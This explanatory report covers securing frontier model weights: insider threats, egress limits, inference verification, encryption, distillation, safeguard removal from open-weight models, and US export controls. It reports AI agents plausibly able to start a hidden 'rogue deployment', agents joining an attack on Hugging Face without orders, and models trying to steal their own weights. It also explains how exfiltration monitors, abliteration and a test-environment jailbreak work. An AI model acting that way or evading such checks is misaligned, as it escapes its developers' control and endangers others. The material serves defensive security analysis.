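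A developer's own agents can also be a threat. They write code, start experiments and hold passwords, so they have much of the access that makes a human employee dangerous. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) examined internal agents at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI and concluded that they plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start a small "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. The agents could not have made such a deployment hard to shut down, but METR expected that to change substantially within months. In July hundreds of OpenAI's agents joined the attack on Hugging Face without orders. Banks and Grassley asked developers how they would respond if a model tried to steal its own weights.

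Several of the usual defences against insiders fail or weaken when the insider is an AI model. A company cannot vet a model through bank records or interviews with former colleagues. Two-person approval is also less effective if copies of one model give both approvals, because a message that misleads the first copy will probably mislead the second. Limiting access works better, because an agent that never has direct access to the weights cannot copy them, whatever its motives. The enclaves in the SL5 draft would provide that separation. Thiergart and colleagues count a disloyal model as a distinct kind of insider but have so far written no measures specifically against it.

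### Whether the protection is worth its cost

The burden on developers rises steeply with each level. SL1 and SL2 consist mainly of measures that any careful company takes. At SL5, researchers must wait for tests and a signature before trying out even a few lines of code on the real model. RAND's experts disagreed most about measures of this kind, which slow work and make it harder for colleagues to share ideas. A company that adopted them alone might fall behind a competitor with worse security, whose model would then be the one worth stealing. A rule that applied to every frontier developer in a country would remove that disadvantage against domestic competitors, but not against foreign ones.

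A state with enough chips has little reason to spend $1 billion stealing weights that it could produce for $50 million, but it would spend that much on a model that it could not build itself, or could not build in time. However, $1 billion is the most that such an operation might cost. RAND points out that a state that has already paid for its tools and hackers can target one more company for far less. A developer should therefore not assume that states will ignore an ordinary frontier model.

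The experts RAND consulted ranged from those who thought SL3 would be enough against every attacker to those who thought no system could seriously hinder a leading intelligence service's top-priority operation. Past breaches of American intelligence agencies support the pessimistic view, since those agencies had vetted staff, guarded buildings and large budgets. Supporters of SL5 can answer that those agencies had to share their secrets among thousands of people, while a developer can keep the weights in a few rooms and restrict what leaves them. Even a defence that eventually fails may delay the theft until the developer has a better model.

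That answer is weakest for a model that is sold to the public. RAND's benchmark for SL5 calls for isolating the weights "except for production use", and the Task Force's network is for research and use inside the company. A developer that sells access to the same model over the internet has to keep copies on servers that accept requests from millions of strangers. It could instead hold back its most dangerous model and sell a weaker one, but only the developer can estimate how much revenue it would lose. Anthropic and OpenAI have both delayed releases for safety reasons this year, but neither has promised to keep a model off the market until it can protect the weights from theft by a state.

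## Technical barriers to copying weights

A developer that sells access to its best model has to send answers out of the data centre without letting the weights leave. The weights are far larger than the answers, which is an advantage that the owner of a customer database does not have.

### Limits on outbound data

Suppose an intruder has taken over the servers that run the model but cannot enter the building. The weights then have to leave over the network, which takes

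T = S/B

where S is the size of the file and B is the fastest rate at which the network lets data out. At 1 MB per second, the example model's 800 GB would take about nine days, and at 10 kB per second about two and a half years. Compressing the weights first shortens these times, as Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026), in *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*, showed.

The limit works even if nobody has noticed the intruder. A simple device on the cable counts bytes and blocks any excess, so the limit holds even if the intruder controls every computer behind the device. This gives the developer's staff days or years to discover the break-in, instead of the two hours an ordinary fast connection would allow. But the limit protects only large files. A cryptographic key of about 32 bytes would pass a limit of 10 kB per second in three milliseconds.

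Customers' answers leave through the same cable, so the developer cannot set the limit below the traffic those answers need. If the example model's answers use 0.4 MB per second, the weights could leave in 23 days. The weights of a very popular service could leave sooner. *Text Compression Can Help Secure Model Weights* roughly estimates that OpenAI produces 1 TB of text a day and that a frontier model is also about 1 TB, so a limit just high enough for the answers would let an intruder copy out the weights in a day. A reader's comment on the post puts both figures at 1 to 10 TB for a single data centre, which gives a similar result. In practice an intruder could hardly use the whole allowance, because customers would stop getting answers and somebody would notice.

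The developer can lower the limit by compressing the answers. In Redwood Research's *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits*, Ryan Greenblatt describes an inner data centre that holds the strong model and an outer one that serves customers. Both hold a copy of a weaker model whose theft the developer could tolerate. The weaker model predicts each token of the answer, and the inner data centre sends only the information needed to correct its predictions. The outer one then rebuilds the exact answer.

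In tests on real chatbot conversations, this kind of compression reduced text to 18 per cent of its original size, and to about 9 per cent when the weaker model had extra training on the topic. With compression to 10 per cent, the limit in the example could fall to 40 kB per second, and copying the weights would take about 230 days.

*Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026), the paper behind the post, also tested a more radical method. A weak model drafts an answer, asks a strong one ten yes-or-no questions and revises the draft using the replies. The strong model sends out only ten bits, compared with about 18,000 for a typical answer to a competition maths problem. The method closed 23 to 72 per cent of the gap between the two models on easier tests but only 7 to 38 per cent on harder ones, so it is not yet reliable enough for paying customers.

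Greenblatt also considers capping the model's total lifetime output below the size of the weights. Suppose the example model generates 15 trillion tokens, as many as it was trained on. Compressed to 9 per cent of their original size, they come to 5.4 TB, nearly seven times the size of the weights. Under his optimistic guess of 0.1 bits per token, they come to about 190 GB, and a cap at that level would prevent the weights from ever leaving over the network. The developer can also reduce the output by keeping the model's intermediate reasoning and discarded drafts internal.

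Greenblatt estimated a 25 per cent chance that limits could fairly cheaply force a thief to get past the building's physical security, and a 60 per cent chance that they would at least be a useful line of defence. He is not a security expert and said he was unsure about current workloads. His plan also depends on searching everyone who leaves the building. An intruder who cannot copy the model might still use it where it is.

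Anthropic introduced what it called "preliminary egress bandwidth controls" with its third level of safeguards in May 2025. They restrict the flow of data out of the secure environments that hold the weights, and security systems can block traffic when unusual bandwidth use suggests a theft. Anthropic expected that the limits would eventually be low enough to make it very difficult for even an intruder with extensive control of its systems to copy the weights before being caught. That implies they were not yet that low in 2025, and the announcement gives no figure. The company said that setting limits had forced it to find out what data normally leaves its systems, which helped it detect other problems.

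### Inference verification

A limit on volume cannot distinguish an ordinary answer from one that carries hidden data, a practice known as steganography. Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration*, developed a check for this. It uses the fact that a language model picks each token partly at random, with random numbers generated from a seed. Another computer with the same model, question and seed should pick nearly the same tokens. The check has four steps:

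1. A gateway between the model and its customers logs every question, answer and seed.
2. A separate verification server picks some of these records at random.
3. It runs each question and answer through a trusted copy of the model in a single pass, which takes several times less computing than writing the answer again.
4. Where a token differs from the one the trusted copy would have picked, the server calculates how likely it is that rounding caused the difference. Security staff investigate the unlikely cases.

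Rounding differences, which also complicate the replay of training runs, left the choice of token open at only about 2 per cent of positions. This limits how much hidden data an answer can carry. A position carries none if the check would accept only one token there, and at most one bit if it would accept two. In a simplified case with two acceptable tokens at 2 per cent of positions, an answer of 1,000 tokens could hide no more than about 20 bits.

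Rinberg and colleagues tested the check on four open-weight models with 3 billion to 30 billion parameters, using 500 prompts from real conversations and answers of up to 500 tokens. For the largest model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, it reduced the data that an intruder could hide to less than 0.5 per cent of the traffic, with a false-positive rate below 1 per cent. A theft would therefore take at least 200 times as long. If the same factor held for the example model, copying it at 0.4 MB per second would take more than 12 years instead of 23 days. Compressing the answers would not add a further tenfold delay, because the check limits hidden data per token and compression does not change the number of tokens.

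These figures hold only if the intruder cannot control the verification server, alter the log, influence the random numbers or predict which answers the server will check. The intruder must also have no other way to get the weights out, such as a stolen drive or signals hidden in the timing of messages. The verification server is easier to defend than the main ones because it does not have to be fast and can be almost completely cut off from the network. The developer might run several verification servers, managed by different teams.

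The developer can check a random sample of answers instead of all of them. If one answer in a hundred carries hidden data, a random sample of 460 has a 99 per cent chance of including at least one. The method only detects theft, so somebody has to respond. The developer can slow down the suspicious account, isolate the server or generate the answer again. The method also finds ordinary software faults, which gives a developer a reason to run it even if nobody tries to steal the weights.

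Rinberg and colleagues left open how to combine evidence from many answers. This matters because about one honest token in a thousand from Qwen3-30B-A3B got the highest suspicion score, and even a rare error becomes almost certain under continuous monitoring. A test with a 1 per cent chance of a false alarm each day has a 97 per cent chance of raising at least one within a year.

Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr (2026), in *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration*, address this with a score that starts at 1. They first use honest answers to measure how often differences of various sizes occur. After each new answer, the monitor multiplies the score by a number above 1 if it finds a suspicious difference and below 1 if it does not. They choose these numbers so that honest traffic does not raise the score on average. Ville's inequality then guarantees that honest traffic has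 at most a 1 in 200 chance of ever pushing the score to the alarm threshold of 200. Adding 0.5 per cent for errors in the initial measurement brings the total risk of a false alarm to at most 1 per cent, however long the monitoring lasts.

On four models, the method detected every simulated attack by an intruder with limited knowledge of the system, typically within 6 to 14 answers, and raised no false alarms. When the intruder was better informed, the method caught some attacks every time, but on one model it caught none within 250 answers. The guarantee holds only while the questions, the model and the software resemble those in the initial measurement, so a developer has to measure again after an update.

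Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues conclude that the remaining leak could be too slow to expose most of the weights but would still let small secrets escape. A password or a customer's private prompt is thousands of times smaller than any model, so developers have to protect such secrets by keeping them off the inference servers.

### Keeping weights encrypted

Outbound limits and inference verification both assume that the intruder can already read the weights. Confidential computing is meant to prevent this by keeping them encrypted everywhere except inside a protected processor that has passed attestation. The developer stores the encrypted weights on ordinary disks and keeps the key on a separate key server. It releases the key as follows:

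1. The protected processor starts up and creates a temporary pair of keys, one public and one private.
2. It sends the key server an attestation that includes the temporary public key.
3. If the attestation is valid and the software is on a list of approved programs, the key server encrypts the weights' key with the temporary public key. Only that processor has the private key needed to open it.
4. The processor decrypts the weights in its protected memory, answers questions and sends out only the answers.

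A thief who copies the disks or intercepts the file on the network therefore gets only encrypted data. A cloud company's administrator who reads the server's ordinary memory also gets only encrypted data, so a developer can rent chips without trusting everyone who maintains them.

The approved program has to read the weights, however, so a flaw in it can expose them. An insider who could add a harmful program to the approved list could get the key without breaking any encryption. Changes to the list therefore need the same two-person approval as changes to the training code. People with physical access have also broken the enclaves in current processors, so encryption cannot replace guards, and an outbound limit is still useful as a backup.

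The slowdown depends mainly on how much data moves in and out of the protected area. Arithmetic inside the processor can run at close to its normal speed, but encrypting that data takes time. Suppose encryption reduces a chip's connection from 50 GB to 4 GB per second. Loading 80 GB of weights then takes 20 seconds instead of less than two, but the server does this only when it starts. An answer of 1,000 tokens is 4 kB and still takes only about a millionth of a second to transfer.

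A large model is harder to protect because it does not fit on one chip. The example model needs at least ten chips, which exchange intermediate results for every token. The developer has to encrypt the links between chips or keep those links inside protected hardware. Training on 10,000 chips moves far more data between chips, so encryption could slow training much more than it slows inference.

If someone steals a copy of the weights anyway, the developer may want to prove where it came from. Brown and colleagues tested forensic watermarks, small hidden marks in the weights that identify a stolen copy, and found that they were reasonably robust and needed few resources. A watermark could help in court or in a diplomatic complaint, but it would not stop the thief from running the model.

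### Copying a model through its answers

A competitor can also copy some of a model's abilities through distillation, which means training another model on its answers. None of these barriers prevents this, because the answers fit within the outbound limit, pass inference verification as genuine outputs, and can be collected while the weights stay encrypted.

In February 2026, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused three Chinese developers of doing this on an "industrial scale". It claimed that they had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts and more than 16 million exchanges with its model Claude:

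| Company | Exchanges claimed | Abilities targeted | Evidence described |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading of answers, replies that avoid censored topics | Shared payment methods, coordinated timing, account data traced to researchers |
| Moonshot | Over 3.4 million | Tool use, coding, data analysis, computer vision | Account data that matched senior staff's public profiles |
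| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding and tool use | Account data, infrastructure, timing that matched its product plans |

Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China, so the companies allegedly bought access from resellers, one of which ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

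At an assumed 1,000 tokens per exchange, 16 million exchanges produce 16 billion tokens, less than 1 per cent of the 2 trillion in the earlier distillation example. That is far too little to train a large model from scratch, but it could still be valuable in the later stages of training, where developers use fewer and better examples. DeepSeek allegedly also had Claude grade answers for reinforcement learning, which takes little text.

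The accusation rests on Anthropic's own records. The company described its evidence but did not publish the account data, so outsiders cannot check the attribution. An accused company could dispute it, particularly where a reseller mixed its requests with those of other customers. It could also argue that learning from answers it paid for is not theft. Anthropic itself calls distillation "a widely used and legitimate training method", and developers routinely use it to make smaller versions of their own models. Fortune (2026) reported that the complaint was about corporate law, but Anthropic's post mentions only its terms of service and regional restrictions.

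Anthropic has built classifiers that look for repetitive prompts, attempts to make Claude write out its reasoning, and coordinated activity across many accounts. It shares technical indicators with other developers and cloud companies, and has tightened identity checks for the educational, research and start-up accounts that resellers exploited most. It is also trying to make answers less useful for training without making them worse for customers. That will be difficult, because a clear and correct answer helps a student model for the same reasons it helps a person. The identity checks are more promising, but they burden honest researchers, and resellers replace banned accounts with new ones.

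Distillation is rarely a full substitute for stolen weights. Brown and colleagues note that distilled models usually perform significantly worse than the original.

Anthropic sees distillation as a reason for export controls, because both the copying and the training that follows need advanced chips. It also argues that the rapid progress of Chinese developers depends "in significant part" on abilities taken from American models. It supports this claim with the number of exchanges but gives no measurement of how much the models improved. If the claim is right, chip controls still limit what a copier can do, but the copier gets more out of each restricted chip because another company has already done the hardest part of the work.

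## Publishing and exporting model weights

Some developers release open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download from the internet. Barriers to copying do not protect these models. US law has so far let developers decide whether to publish their weights, although the government has twice tried to control where closed models go.

### A decision that cannot be reversed

Controls on publication work only before release, when a developer can test the model, delay it or keep it closed, and a government could require any of these. After release, nobody can recall the copies. If a website deleted the example model's files after one day, someone with a single gigabit connection could already have downloaded them 13 times. NTIA, a US government agency that studied open weights in 2024, noted that developers also can no longer control or see what users do with the model.

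That loss of visibility matters because the developer of a closed model can sometimes catch misuse. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* reports that Anthropic found people using Claude in ways that could support the development of biological weapons, and banned and reported their accounts. If they had run an open-weight model on their own chips, its developer would have had no accounts to ban.

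Downloaders can also remove the safeguards. A developer trains a model to refuse dangerous requests by adjusting its weights, so anyone who has the weights can adjust them back. One method is fine-tuning, or further training, on examples of a model obeying such requests. If this took 10 million tokens, the example model would need

6 × (4 × 10^11) × 10^7 = 2.4 × 10^19 FLOP

which is about 17 chip-hours, or $33. A method called abliteration needs even less. The user compares the model's activations on requests it refuses and requests it accepts, finds the pattern that goes with refusal, and removes it from the weights. Hugging Face lists more than 8,000 models under the search term "abliterated", according to CBS News.

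Users can often prompt a model into breaking its rules without changing its weights, which is known as jailbreaking. The security company Mindgard did this to Kimi 2.6, an open-weight model from the Chinese developer Moonshot, by convincing it that it was in a test environment. Developers of closed models, which have the same weakness, can fix it on their own servers, but Moonshot cannot update the copies that other people run.

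### What remains controllable

After publication, a government can still order hosting sites to remove a model, which would stop casual users but not people who already have the files or can get them from a friend or a foreign site. It can also bar cloud companies from running the model for customers they have not identified. This would hinder large-scale use, but not someone who runs a single copy on their own chips.

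Liability is another option. A court could hold a company responsible for harm done by a product built on an open-weight model, or hold the model's original developer responsible for publishing it without adequate testing. The threat of a lawsuit would influence developers mainly before they publish. It would have little effect on an anonymous user who has removed the safeguards, or on a developer in a country that does not enforce the judgment.

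### Safeguards meant to survive modification

Publication would be less risky if the safeguards were hard to remove. In 2025, researchers at EleutherAI, the UK AI Security Institute and other organisations tested one approach in *Deep Ignorance*. They filtered text about dangerous biology out of the training data for models with 6.9 billion parameters, so that the models never learned it. The models then resisted fine-tuning on up to 300 million tokens of text about biological threats, far more than earlier safeguards had withstood.

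That is a real improvement on a refusal that costs a few dollars to remove. But fine-tuning the example model on 300 million tokens would take only about 500 chip-hours, or $1,000, and a serious attacker could spend much more. The filtered models could also use dangerous information in the prompt. Filtering is harder to apply to hacking, because much of what an attacker needs to know is ordinary programming.

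Dario Amodei also sees promise in modular training, which Anthropic and the company AE Studio have studied. It aims to confine certain abilities to separable parts of a model, so that a developer could leave those parts out.

Few developers test for this kind of modification. In *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches*, Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) argue that most current tests were designed for closed models and so miss risks specific to open ones. They reviewed 37 families of open-weight models released between January 2025 and April 2026. Only one fulfilled the practices they checked for, and most fulfilled none.

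### The export rule for weights

The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 dealt mostly with chips, but it also placed the first export controls on model weights. BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) justified these controls by warning that advanced models could help people without expertise make weapons of mass destruction, and support cyberattacks and mass surveillance.

The rule applied to closed models trained with at least 10^26 operations, including any later fine-tuning. According to Mondaq's *BIS Issues Long-Awaited Export Controls On AI*, BIS did not believe any existing model met this definition but expected the most advanced ones to do so soon. A company would have needed a licence to send the weights of such a model to any other country. BIS would normally have refused the licence if the recipient was headquartered outside the United States and 18 listed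 partner countries, which included Japan and Germany.

Companies from the listed countries could have moved weights without a licence to data centres abroad that met strict security rules, except in embargoed countries. BIS (2025) required them to keep the weights on machines that no other organisation used and to limit how fast data could leave through each connection. If a connection was fast enough to transmit the weights within six months, the company could use it only for a narrow, carefully reviewed interface, such as the one that carries customers' questions and answers. For an 800 GB file, this restriction would apply to any connection faster than about 51 kB per second.

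The rule also covered weights that a foreign company trained on chips subject to US export controls. A French developer that trained its best closed model on Nvidia chips in Paris would have needed the US government's permission to send the weights to a Brazilian customer.

Open weights were exempt because, as ArentFox Schiff's *The Parting Blow* explains, US export regulations do not apply to "published" technology. BIS extended the exemption to closed models no more advanced than the best published one, since an adversary could download the published model instead. The threshold would therefore have risen with each major open release. For example, if matching the best open model took 3 × 10^26 operations, a company could have exported a closed model trained with 2 × 10^26 without a licence.

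This had two odd results. The text did not limit the comparison to American models, so a Chinese developer could have removed American weights from control by publishing a better model. And an American company that could not get a licence to send its weights to a single customer in India could lawfully have published them worldwide, including in China.

The government gave up enforcing the rule in May 2025, the month exporters would have had to start complying, so BIS never tested it in practice. A year later, the rule was still in the Code of Federal Regulations, according to GAO, the congressional audit office. National Law Review's summary of the November 2026 rule that rescinded it lists no new controls on weights.

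### The June 2026 directive

In the meantime, Commerce restricted two models without a general rule. On 12 June 2026 it sent Anthropic a letter requiring a licence before any foreign national, including Anthropic employees in the United States, could access the company's Mythos and Fable models. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the letter reportedly followed a warning that researchers had found a way around the safeguards and could use the models to find and exploit unknown software flaws. Anthropic said it could not block only foreign nationals at short notice, so it switched the models off for everyone.

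Two weeks later Commerce exempted some "trusted partners" from the restriction on Mythos 5. It lifted the controls on both models the following week, after Anthropic agreed to look for security risks and to cooperate with the government, as DW reported.

| | January 2025 rule | June 2026 directive |
|---|---|---|
| What it covered | Weights of closed models above 10^26 operations | Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models |
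| Who needed a licence | Any company exporting such weights | Anthropic |
| Foreign customers using the model online | Allowed | Needed a licence |
| Outcome | Never enforced, rescinded in November 2026 | Lifted within weeks, on conditions |

The directive went further than the rule because it treated use over the internet as an export. BIS had advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote access to software was not an export, and Mayer Brown calls the new position novel. An Anthropic customer with staff in Canada sued to have the directive struck down. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) says that Commerce had used such private letters before, mostly for sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, but never this broadly.

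Commerce therefore has no standing rule on weights, though it could send another letter. A letter can be effective against a closed model, since Anthropic was able to withdraw two models worldwide, but it would not affect copies that people had already downloaded. Foreign customers may conclude that a decision in Washington could end their access to a rented model overnight.

The government's newer, voluntary review of advanced models does not fill the gap either. Tech Brew's *The White House sets open weights free* reported in August that it apparently leaves out open-weight models. Tech Policy Press published an argument for including them, which addressed the usual objection that testing is pointless if users can remove the safeguards within minutes. That objection is sound only if evaluators test the model as released, and they could instead remove the safeguards themselves before testing.

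### The case for open weights

In July 2026 Moonshot released Kimi K3, an open-weight model that came close to the best American ones. Reports followed that US officials might ban American companies from using Chinese open-weight models. More than 70 companies responded with an open letter, Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). Nvidia, Meta, Google and OpenAI signed it, but Anthropic did not. Willison (2026) counted 235 signatories by 2 August.

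The letter argues that open weights let hospitals, universities and start-ups use advanced AI without training their own models or paying frontier-model prices for simple tasks. A customer that runs its own copy keeps control of its data, can adapt the model and does not depend on one supplier. Open weights also let more companies compete. If a few closed models dominated instead, a breach or failure in one would affect everyone who relied on it.

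The signatories concede that released weights are "beyond the original developer's control" and that modified versions are hard to trace. But they argue that attackers will use advanced AI anyway, so defenders need models of similar ability, and that outsiders can find and fix flaws in an open model that they could not examine in a closed one. They also warn that early restrictions could drive innovation overseas.

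Hugging Face's experience after the July attack supports the point about defenders. When its staff tried to work out what OpenAI's agents had done, the safeguards on closed models such as Claude Opus and Fable wrongly flagged their analysis as an attempted attack and blocked their requests, so the company used open-weight models instead. Developers of closed models could avoid this by giving vetted defenders a less restricted version, as Anthropic did with Mythos 5. But a company that has just been hacked may not have time to apply, and small organisations may never be approved.

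Many of the signatories sell chips, cloud services or software used to run open models, and would profit if more people used those models. Google and OpenAI are less obvious supporters, since most of their models are closed.

### Amodei's reply

Amodei responded three days after the letter on the website of Anthropic, which sells closed models and so has the opposite commercial interest. Critics had accused the company of wanting to protect its business, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026). Amodei wrote that Anthropic had "never advocated for a ban on open-weights models" and called models without dangerous abilities a public good. He argued that barring American businesses from using Chinese models would do nothing to prevent misuse, because terrorists and criminals are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses.

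He disputes the letter's claim that wide access helps defenders more than attackers, and fears the reverse is true in biology. A capable model might let someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon with easily obtained materials, while developing and distributing a defence takes years. The analogy with open-source software is weaker here because a programmer can publish a fix in a day, which nobody can do with a vaccine.

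Amodei wants mandatory tests for cyber, biological and alignment risks before the release of any sufficiently capable model, open or closed. Smaller models from start-ups and universities would be exempt. He accepts that open models might turn out to be safe enough, and says tests should settle the question. He also accepts that the tests would have to be global to work, which means China would have to take part.

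### Whether one country's restraint matters

The dispute is largely about whether withholding weights in one country helps when developers in another publish comparable ones. Epoch AI estimates that open models trail the best closed ones by about four months. The UK AI Security Institute estimates the gap at four to seven months on cyber tasks. If a foreign developer would publish an equally capable model anyway, an American developer that keeps its weights closed delays the danger by about the length of that gap.

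A few months can be useful for software, because developers of operating systems and browsers could use a closed model to find and repair flaws before attackers had an open one. They would have to release their repairs faster than Brotli's developers did. Four months is far too short for biology, where Amodei himself expects a defence to take years. His argument is therefore a weak case for an American restriction alone, but a much stronger one for an agreement that includes China.

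NTIA recommended using the time it takes open models to catch up with closed ones as a warning period. Closed models' current capabilities are a good indication of what open models will be able to do later, so a government can learn what to prepare for by testing the leading closed models.

The estimates could mislead in either direction. They compare only released models, and OpenAI and Anthropic have both held models back this year, so open models may be further behind the true frontier than they appear. But an average can hide specific abilities where open models have already caught up. Moonshot says its own model, Kimi K3, still trails the best closed models overall but does better than Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol at rebuilding software projects from scratch.

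Researchers could measure the gap on dangerous tasks specifically, with the safeguards removed from both kinds of model. They could also watch what happens when American developers block distillation. Amodei says distillation is what brings Chinese developers to within a few months of the frontier. If he is right, the gap should widen once distillation stops, and withholding American weights would buy more time. If the gap stays the same, Chinese developers can produce these abilities on their own, and withholding American weights achieves little.

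Records of real attacks would also help. If investigators mostly found criminals using hijacked accounts on closed models, open weights would be adding less to the danger than Amodei fears. But such records would undercount attacks that use open models, because the developer of a closed model can search its logs for misuse, while a criminal who runs a downloaded model leaves no logs that anyone else holds.
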